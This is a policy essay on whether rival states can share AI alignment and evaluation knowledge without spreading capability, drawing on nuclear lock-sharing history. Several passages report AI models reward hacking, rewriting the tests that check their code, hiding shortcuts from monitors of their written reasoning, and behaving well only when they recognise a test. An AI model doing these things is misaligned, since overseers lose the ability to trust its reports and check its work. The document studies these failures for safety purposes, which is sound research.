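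Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes a strong link between civil programmes and weapons. Miller finds that, historically, countries with energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller agrees that a civil programme gives a country more technical ability to build a bomb, but argues that it also has political effects that discourage doing so. Foreign suppliers and intelligence services watch the country more closely, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort. A country that depends on imported fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions.

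In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues that most countries could develop a simple centrifuge for enriching uranium without much foreign help. If so, denying them the technology achieves less than its supporters hope, and most countries hold back because they do not want the bomb or fear the consequences of seeking it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Miller studies energy programmes as a whole, whereas Brown and Kaplow find their effect for a particular kind of assistance. Civil nuclear help can increase a country's ability to build weapons and still reduce the chance that it tries, if the help comes with inspectors and a continuing supply of fuel that the giver can cut off. An AI agency that gave only knowledge would have less of this leverage, because a country that has received a training method can keep using it without further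 help.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

Atoms for Peace shared civil technology, but a few other episodes are closer to the AI problem because they concerned the safety of the weapons themselves. The main source on them is Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which examines why the United States helped other nuclear states secure their arsenals in some cases but not in others.

Much of the nuclear record concerns the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, which only a higher authority can release. The lock is meant to stop a thief, a rebellious officer or an ally's soldiers from using a weapon they physically hold. At the end of 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with only a light American guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for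 the weapons stationed there.

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a Soviet weapon that went off without orders could have started a war as easily as an American one. Between 1961 and 1963, American officials and scientists told their Soviet counterparts about the locks. John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, also described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, although it is hard to know how much the American disclosures contributed.

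The officials could do this safely because they shared an idea without sharing the device itself. The idea was that a warhead should have a coded lock and that central authorities should hold the code. Soviet engineers could build a simple version themselves, and they learned nothing from the idea about how American warheads worked or how to defeat the American locks. Because they did not need to install foreign parts, they had no reason to fear that the Americans had hidden something inside.

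The disclosure carried some risk, because anyone who knows that weapons need a code also knows that cutting off the people who hold the code could make the weapons useless. American officials evidently thought this a small risk to accept for a lower chance of an unauthorised Soviet launch. The disclosure revealed something about American forces but did not cause proliferation.

### Why complex devices were harder to share

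Engineers built later, much more sophisticated locks deep into the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them, and some versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. To fit such a lock, an engineer has to know a good deal about the weapon around it. Sharing the lock with another country also depends on tacit knowledge from building and testing it, so specialists from the two countries have to work together, possibly for years. Either side may reveal secrets about its weapons in the process. Ding argues that, for this reason, a leading state's wish to make a rival safer is not enough for complex technology, and the scientists on both sides also need to trust each other.

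The United States did not transfer such technology to China between 1990 and 1999, although Chinese weapons scientists were interested. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos for over a decade, traces the two countries' scientific ties to the political opening of the early 1970s in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). China was then a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges on subjects such as protecting nuclear materials. The exchanges were only a few years old when a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, and they ended soon afterwards. The accusation made every technical conversation look like a possible leak and made it politically hard for anyone in Washington to propose more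 exchanges.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had an urgent reason to help Pakistan secure its weapons, because terrorists were active in the country and might get a warhead. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that the US government had spent almost $100 million on training and on equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. But by 2003, when Ding's case ends, it had not transferred its advanced locks.

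Part of the reason was legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and American secrecy law protects much of what an engineer would have to explain. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. Neither side wanted to reveal as much as the other needed to know. The Pakistanis would have had to understand the lock completely to rule out such a switch, and the Americans would have had to learn how Pakistani warheads worked to fit it.

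Some Americans also worried that the locks would make Pakistan's arsenal more dangerous. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads in pieces, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, which is a crude but effective safety measure. With reliable locks, the army might have felt able to keep assembled weapons ready to fire, which would leave less time to stop a war in a crisis with India. Because of this effect, known as risk compensation, a donor has to consider how a safety measure will change the recipient's behavior.

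In the Russian case, the United States did share complex safety technology. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that poorly paid guards or scientists would sell warheads or bomb material. Scientists from the two countries already knew each other a little from measuring each other's nuclear tests in 1988. In 1993 Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart ran joint experiments on powerful magnetic fields, a non-threatening subject that interested both. In December 1994 the governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information about warhead safety and security. Ding follows the cooperation until 2007 and attributes much of its success to the relationships between the scientists.

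Four cases are too few to establish why some transfers happened and others did not. Trust between scientists tended to be greatest where political relations were also good, so their effects are hard to separate. In the 1990s Russia was weak and needed the money. It also had as much experience with warheads as the United States, so an accidental disclosure would have taught its engineers little. China and Pakistan had far more to gain from such a disclosure. Pakistan is the strongest evidence for Ding's argument, because the United States had a strong motive to share and the complex technology was still not transferred.

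RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons for AI from the history of these locks. First, governments should introduce their experts to each other before an emergency, because existing working relationships make later cooperation possible. Second, help with safety may also advance the recipient's capabilities, so RAND suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on risk-management protocols and incident reporting.

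These lessons conflict somewhat. The Russian and American scientists came to trust each other by doing technical work together, and officials who only compare protocols may not build the same relationships. Joint work on a subject of limited military value, such as the magnetic field experiments, is one way to build trust while revealing little about weapons.

Such relationships can also survive political tension, at least for a time. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. The programme covered subjects such as protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism, and built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. Strategic competition has since derailed official talks on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a US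 non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. But experts from both countries met again in July 2026, at a centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### How nuclear plants handle the conflict

Power stations face a version of the same problem every day. Nuclear specialists use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for preventing deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage. In AI, safety corresponds roughly to worries about loss of control, and security to worries about misuse. The standard discussion is *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Group.

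The group's general rule is transparency for safety and confidentiality for security. If a valve fails at one plant, the operator should tell other plants so that the same accident does not happen again. Safety staff already customarily share this kind of information. Details of a plant's guards, barriers and weak points should go only to the few people who need them. News of an attempted attack also requires care because it may encourage imitators.

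INSAG-24 allows exceptions in both directions. The public may need some general information about security to trust a plant, and operators should sometimes withhold safety information because it would help an attacker. The report's example is a probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers work out which combinations of failures could lead to serious damage and how likely each is. The analysis helps them prevent accidents, but it could also show a saboteur what to break. An accident can also expose a weakness that a saboteur could exploit.

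Evaluators' notes on how they got dangerous answers out of an AI model are a close parallel. In both fields, someone has to read a document and judge what a hostile reader could do with it before deciding whether to release it, even if it is labeled "safety."

Nuclear specialists cannot keep safety and security knowledge in separate departments. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), written jointly by two IAEA advisory groups, explains how plants choose which equipment to protect most heavily. For complex systems, only safety experts can identify the parts whose failure would release radiation. Security experts then decide how to guard those parts. Without the safety experts' analysis, security staff might protect the wrong equipment.

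The two advisory groups recommend cooperation, risk assessment and a professional evaluation of how confidential each kind of information is. They think operators can usually share general experience and the principles behind their protection without weakening it, and that this may even deter attackers. They want to protect specific information about security systems and about the threats a plant prepares for. INSAG-24 also says that one management structure at each plant should be responsible for both safety and security, and that many countries see advantages in having a single regulator for both. If responsibility is split, a security office may restrict a document without noticing that it could prevent an accident elsewhere.

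This is guidance from experienced people, and neither document measures how well it works. It does show that a mature industry manages the conflict through continuing judgement, with a general rule and named exceptions. Nuclear plants probably lose less by this compromise than AI developers would. Much of what plants keep secret is local, such as the position of a fence or the timing of a patrol, and another plant loses little by not knowing it. AI models often have the same weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways. A method that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, so the details that would help an attacker are often the ones that other developers need to fix their own models.

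### How far the comparison with AI carries

The nuclear cases most strongly support sharing general ideas. If an AI laboratory told a rival only why its model deceives testers, the rival's researchers could check their own training process, just as Soviet engineers could design their own locks for nuclear weapons.

The fear of backdoors also carries over to AI. A Chinese laboratory would hesitate to run an American company's safety software on its best models, and an American laboratory would be at least as wary of Chinese software. Unlike a sealed lock, code is open for the recipient to read. That doesn't help much if the safety tool is itself a trained model, because researchers cannot yet reliably find a hidden flaw by examining a model's weights.

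Leaked knowledge can become dangerous faster in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison. The Acheson-Lilienthal report could recommend releasing theory early because a country that had all of it would still need a major programme lasting many years to produce a weapon. That programme would require uranium and large industrial plants. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which is why Belfield would control their supply. But a rival that already has the chips can try out a new training method as soon as it learns of it. Stolen model weights are also easy to copy, unlike a stolen warhead.

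The locks also differ from alignment techniques in that they guard against misuse by people, who might use a weapon without permission. A warhead has no tendency to get round its own lock, and engineers can test whether the lock holds. A model that can detect a test may pass it and still be unsafe. A state that gave its rival an alignment technique would therefore find it harder to know whether the technique had worked than it would with a lock.

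Above all, a lock does not change a warhead's explosive force, so a country that learns to build locks has not learned to build better bombs. Much AI safety work can't be separated from capability in this way, because developers make a model safer by changing how they train it, and the same training determines what the model can do. The history of the locks suggests that separation makes sharing easier. The simple early version was easy to share as an idea, but sharing became harder once engineers had built the mechanism into the warhead. An alignment technique that is part of training is more deeply embedded than any of these locks.

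Some AI safeguards resemble the early locks on nuclear weapons because developers can add them to a finished model without retraining it. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a second system that monitors what the model does. Describing such a monitor to a rival, much as American officials described their locks in 1962, would be safer than sharing a change to the training process.

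## Can alignment techniques be shared without spreading capability?

Alignment techniques differ in how much sharing them would strengthen a rival. Some change how developers train a model, some help people understand an existing model, and some are advice about what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability research and a training mistake that Google reported in October 2026 cover most of this range.

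### Training a model on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that has learned to predict text. Developers have it write several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and in the standard version the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

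P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 88%. Finally, the original model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because heavy training against the reward model tends to produce bad answers that score well.

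This procedure is not specific to safety. If the raters prefer honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests, the model tends to become more honest and harder to misuse. But RAND points out that the same method can teach a model to promote freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. It can also teach a fault, as in the example of the deceptive model, where graders rewarded answers for looking right.

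Raters also prefer useful answers. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training seems mainly to have made existing ability easier to use. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams a year later, the model averaged about 74% both before and after this kind of training. But for a government that wants help with cyberattacks, a model that follows instructions is far more valuable than an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

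An agency would have struggled to foresee that reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique, would also advance capabilities. When researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, they tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, and commercial chatbots were five years away. Developers around the world now use the technique or its descendants, so an agency could no longer keep it secret.

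### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what each part of a trained model does. They record the activity inside the model as it processes text, guess what one component does, then switch it off to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The main purpose is assurance, because researchers who could see that a model was planning to deceive its testers would not have to rely on its answers.

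One well-known discovery shows how this work can lead to more efficient models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described model components they called induction heads. When a word recurs in a text, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. After one mention of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, for example, a second "Acheson" would make "Lilienthal" a likely next word.

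The discovery gave engineers a precise description of something a good language model must be able to do, though it did not improve any model directly. Later that year, a team led from Stanford University tested for this skill while designing H3, an architecture that replaces most of a model's attention layers. Attention compares each word with the words before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Earlier designs of the same kind had done badly on the test, so the team added parts that could pass it.

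RAND says interpretability research has inspired new architectures in a few cases. These systems are no safer, but developers with fewer resources can afford them, including Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

Any one interpretability paper probably adds little risk of spreading capability. Most interpretability results have not been used to design more efficient architectures, and engineers also find such architectures without help from safety research. The risk is hard to remove by review because a paper on induction heads, for example, contains no instructions for building a better model that a reviewer could flag. An agency could still reduce the risk by sharing methods for examining models and conclusions about a model's safety, while withholding details of unpublished architectures.

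### A warning about written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For instance, a programming model might rewrite the tests that check its code. If developers penalise reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

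Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

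Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

A rival laboratory that receives this warning learns to check whether its own penalties apply to a model's reasoning. Its models do not become more powerful, and its researchers keep a way of noticing when a model cheats. Someone who wanted a model to hide its cheating could also use the finding, but only if they already controlled the model's training.

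Such a warning may not reach the people who need it even after it is published. The finding takes up a short passage in a long report, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) drew attention to it on the forum LessWrong. Safety researchers already knew of the general danger, yet the mistake still happened at one of the most experienced laboratories. An agency could therefore help just by collecting warnings that are already public and sending them to the engineers who run training.

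Researchers can also spread this kind of knowledge as a norm. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list norms about written reasoning among the highlights of their safety team's work at Google DeepMind. By their own assessment, this work changed what the field thinks about such reasoning.

### Measuring the link between safety and capability

An agency reviewing many techniques would want to measure how much each one also advances capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how closely safety and capability are linked. The title is their term for presenting capability advances as safety advances.

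They collected the scores of 26 chat models of the time on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

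Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
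|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
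| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety tests correlated with capability about as strongly, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The results also depended on whether a test covered knowledge or behaviour. More capable models scored higher on knowledge of ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what those users wanted to hear.

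These models are now far out of date, so the figures may differ for current ones. Later work supports at least one of the conclusions, that tests of truthfulness mostly measured accuracy. In 2025 several of the same researchers introduced MASK, a test that measures what a model believes and then whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. On this test, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

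### Why a correlation cannot clear or condemn a technique

These correlations describe tests, but an agency has to decide whether to share particular techniques. Suppose it is reviewing a method that improves scores on TruthfulQA. The correlation of 81% shows that models with high scores on that test also tended to be more capable, largely because their developers had used more computing to train them. It does not show that applying the method to a model would make it better at mathematics.

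Ren and colleagues give a good example from their own data. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what turns out to be true, and lower scores are better. Across language models it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. But it is the sum of two parts, one for badly judged confidence and one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, the simplest version is:

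Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

A model that is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure has a Brier score of 0.33 (lower is better), of which 0.09 is a penalty for overconfidence. If a technique teaches it to say 60% instead, that penalty disappears and the score improves to 0.24, although the model answers no more questions correctly. The technique is entirely separable from accuracy, even though the score correlates almost perfectly with accuracy across models.

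A low correlation also proves little, because a training method that makes models resist jailbreaks might also make them better at long tasks, and a comparison between different models would not reveal it. The direct test is to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the technique. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will run this test consistently if it is voluntary, because switching to a better model is an easier way to improve a popular safety score. An agency could make the test a condition of review.

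The correlations are more useful for deciding where a rival needs help. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, the rival will probably get much of it without help. Sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks did not improve with capability among the models of 2024, so techniques for reducing them would have provided safety improvements that greater capability did not.

### Automated researchers and measurable failures

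*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports many such before-and-after tests. The researchers used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and obedience to jailbreaks. The agents worked on open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

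Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method and write it up, and then train the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure. The agents could see each other's results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

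share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

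The agents were not allowed to have the small models imitate a stronger one, so most methods built their training data at least partly from the small model's own answers. This matters for proliferation because the American complaint about distillation is that Chinese firms copied abilities from stronger models. A method that uses only the recipient's own model does not pass on abilities that way.

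Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check shows that developers can often reduce a failure without making the model much worse in those areas. It reveals less about whether sharing a method would spread capability, because it would not reject a method that made the model better. It would also have missed the deceptive model's improvement at long tasks in the example. An agency would have to test for improvements as well as losses, and include the abilities that worry its members most, such as hacking.

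The experiment also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably improved it. Still, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, and giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

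In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a test of all ten failures to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been improving its results on this kind of test, so the trial does not show that the early version was nearly as well aligned as the released one in other ways.

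### Would a rival find the technique anyway?

In January 2025, before these experiments, RAND advised the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China. It preferred cooperation on risk management, including "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and commitments to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. Governments could also compare their experience of running safety institutes. The United States was clearly ahead in technical safety and would have given away more than it received. On the other topics it could have learned from China, whose three existing AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting.

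RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's highly skilled researchers will eventually discover most of the same techniques. But it argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

RAND's point about short leads is a good reason to withhold a method that mainly makes models more powerful. It is a weaker reason to withhold one that mainly prevents accidents, because during a six-month lead the rival trains and runs models without the fix. If progress speeds up, those models will be more powerful, and an accident with them may be worse. The point therefore makes the timing of both the benefit and the harm of withholding more important, but it does not settle which is greater, or whether a well-controlled AI in a rival's hands would itself be a danger.

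Much technical knowledge already crosses borders through open publication. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. A government that refused official technical cooperation but allowed open publication would withhold only what its laboratories had not published. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that rivals might reasonably share a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval, provided that sharing it does not reveal commercial or national security secrets.

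RAND's distinction between technical and non-technical subjects is simple to apply, but it would exclude some of the safest things to share. The warning about written reasoning is technical, yet it would do almost nothing to improve a rival's capabilities. No one would have learned to look for the mistake from a discussion of risk-management frameworks.

The automated experiments make it more likely that developers will rediscover fixes for failures they can measure. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a description of the behaviour, the names of the tests and a starting score, but no solution. At the average pace, five agents overtook the best human idea for about $130 in model fees, plus the cost of the chips. It is reasonable to infer that telling a rival exactly what is wrong, and giving it a good way to measure the problem, may soon be nearly the same as telling it the fix. The experiment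 did not test sharing between rivals, and the inference depends on several conditions.

The rival would need agents about as good as Opus 4.8 and probably access to published research. In a trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 29% of the gap with a survey of earlier work and 21% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Above all, the rival would need several good tests. Methods that the agents developed against only one test did not generalize well, and the agents had nothing to work against when a failure was too new or rare for anyone to have built a test.

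Deception is especially hard to remove from a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because a method that appears to work might only have taught the model to recognise tests better. A reliable way to detect this fault may be more useful than any particular fix. But the detection tests then become a problem, because developers might also train models to pass them.

If the inference is right, an agency could often share a problem with a rival and withhold the solution. The rival would find its own method, as Soviet engineers did with their nuclear locks. Withholding the solution would also achieve less, because the rival might need only days to develop its own.

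### Which techniques an agency could share

Warnings about training mistakes are the safest kind of alignment knowledge to share, and an agency could normally send them to all developers, including a rival's. It would only have to remove details that reveal an unreleased model's abilities or design. General explanations of why a failure occurs should be shared almost as freely.

Filters and monitors, the closest AI equivalent of the early nuclear locks, are also good candidates for sharing. The agency could publish the general design but give the exact rules only to developers, because an attacker who knew the rules could look for ways around them.

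An agency can share narrow fixes for measurable failures, such as most of those the automated researchers found, after testing the same model before and after each fix. If the test shows no important gain in capability, there is little reason to withhold the method, particularly from a rival that could soon find one itself. Interpretability methods can be shared about as freely. There is a small risk that they will inspire better architectures. No test can measure that risk in advance, but an agency that wants anyone to be able to detect hidden deception will probably have to accept it.

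General training methods that make models more useful are the hardest to share safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was one such method. Another is the training change in the example, which stopped the model's deception and also improved its work on long tasks. The agency could first send the rival the explanation of the fault and withhold the training change while the rival's researchers looked for their own fix. If they found none and kept training more powerful models, the case for sharing the change would become much stronger.

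## Can evaluation methods be shared?

If a rival can often find its own fix once it has a good test for a fault, the test may be the most useful thing an agency could give it. But some parts of an evaluation are much more sensitive than others. To test whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, for example, evaluators settle on a procedure, such as how many attempts the model gets and how graders mark its answers. They write questions, and they need software to put these to the model and record what it does. They also look for the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best performance. Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised to add safeguards or stop.

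| Part | What a rival could learn from it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | How to run a sound test | Low |
| Software | How to run many tests cheaply | Low |
| Questions | Dangerous facts, or material to train a model on | Low to very high, depending on the subject |
| Elicitation technique | How to get more out of its own models | Low if general or widely known, high if new |
| Score | How capable the model is | Low for a released model, higher for a secret one |
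| Threshold | Which dangers worry the developer, and when it will act | Usually low |

A threshold alone reveals little about any model. But if a rival also learns that the developer has just added the safeguards tied to that threshold, it can estimate the model's score.

### Elicitation techniques can improve a model

Bucknall and colleagues give the instruction to "think step by step" as an example of a sensitive elicitation technique. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. Without retraining, one OpenAI model's score rose from 18% to 79% on a set of simple problems and from 10% to 41% on a harder set. An evaluator who left out the phrase would have badly underestimated the model, but anyone who read the notes of an evaluator who used it could have improved their own model's arithmetic just by adding the phrase.

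Developers soon built the idea into their products. Bucknall and colleagues note that some put the instruction to think step by step in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. From 2024 developers also trained models to reason at length before answering, so giving these models the instruction adds little.

An elicitation technique is therefore most sensitive when it is new, and an agency would have to review its decisions about what to share as techniques spread. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) also stresses the need to keep monitoring the changing factors that affect such decisions.

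Governments already publish general advice on elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, published a guide called *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to try different wordings and levels of reasoning effort, and to record each change. As a starting point, it suggests trying these changes on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest, which the evaluators have not looked at. Otherwise, they may choose settings that suit only the questions they used to try the changes, and overestimate the model's ability.

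None of this would surprise a leading developer in any country. There is a stronger case for withholding an unpublished trick that doubles a model's success at hacking. But withholding it is also risky, because a rival that doesn't know the trick may test its own model, get a low score and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

### A test can become a training target

A good test of a dangerous skill also lets developers measure their progress towards it. Bucknall and colleagues worry that such a test could guide someone who wants to build a system with that skill.

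Automation makes the worry more serious. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents reduced deception and other faults in a model by searching for ways to raise its test scores. Given a good test of the ability to write malware, similar agents could presumably search for ways to improve that ability. The experiment did not try this, and the agents would also need suitable training data, but the possibility is a reason to be more careful about sharing tests of dangerous skills than tests of honesty.

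Developers try to raise their scores on ordinary tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which found that one company tried 27 private versions of its model there and published the best result. Models also pick up test questions by accident when developers train them on text from the internet. Another study cited in the paper found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A model that has seen the answers may get a high score without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

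Evaluators therefore have reason to keep some questions secret even from developers they trust. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness by default but makes an exception for these questions. A developer can use published questions to generate many similar ones and train on those, so the institute concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce the problem substantially.

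This secrecy also protects the rival, whose next model might otherwise pick up the laboratory's test for deception by accident.

### Questions can contain dangerous facts

Some evaluation questions are themselves dangerous, because testing whether a model knows how to make a weapon may require detailed questions on the subject and their correct answers.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to get round this problem. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the benchmark consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions avoid the most hazardous knowledge and cover subjects close to it, on the theory that a model that knows these subjects probably knows much of the hazardous material too. Specialists removed questions that seemed too sensitive to publish, and the team checked the set against American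 export controls.

The team then used the test as a target for lowering a model's score, whereas Bucknall and colleagues fear its use to raise scores. They altered a small open-weight model so that its score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Its general knowledge hardly suffered. Other researchers later recovered most of the lost ability by training the altered model on ten unrelated examples. So a model with a low WMDP score may still have dangerous knowledge that is hard to reach.

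Leaving out the most dangerous detail also makes a test less informative. A model can know a great deal of biology without being able to help someone whose experiment keeps failing. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test. These results are much better evidence of a model's practical usefulness, but the questions are more sensitive for the same reason, and SecureBio did not release them to the public.

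An agency would face the same choice with each new test: publish a proxy that anyone can use, or keep a more realistic test for a few recipients. As a partial remedy, ISED suggests explaining how experts wrote and checked the secret questions, and perhaps adding some harmless invented examples. Outsiders could then judge the test's quality, though they could not run it.

### Which areas are easiest for rivals?

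In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety, including evaluations, on the four risks of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Enables sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
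| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues prefer protocols and verification because of these ratings, but the ratings are expert judgements and the differences between them are modest. No risk is rated above moderate, and they say rivals need not avoid the two harder areas.

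Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident or what a company's safety plan should contain. They are easy to share because they mostly record what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The American and Chinese governments also seem to have had similar concerns. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents from governments and companies in the two countries. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since withdrawn one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI.

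This part of the ranking still holds for general procedures. It becomes less reliable as protocols get more specific, because a detailed protocol for testing hacking ability has to explain how to elicit it. Politics can also hinder sharing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies use international standards to promote their own interests. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST said its AI centre would continue to advocate for American interests in international discussions on evaluation (NIST, 2026).

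Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing a training run used. The two sides can agree in advance what to check, so the inspector need not learn much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution.

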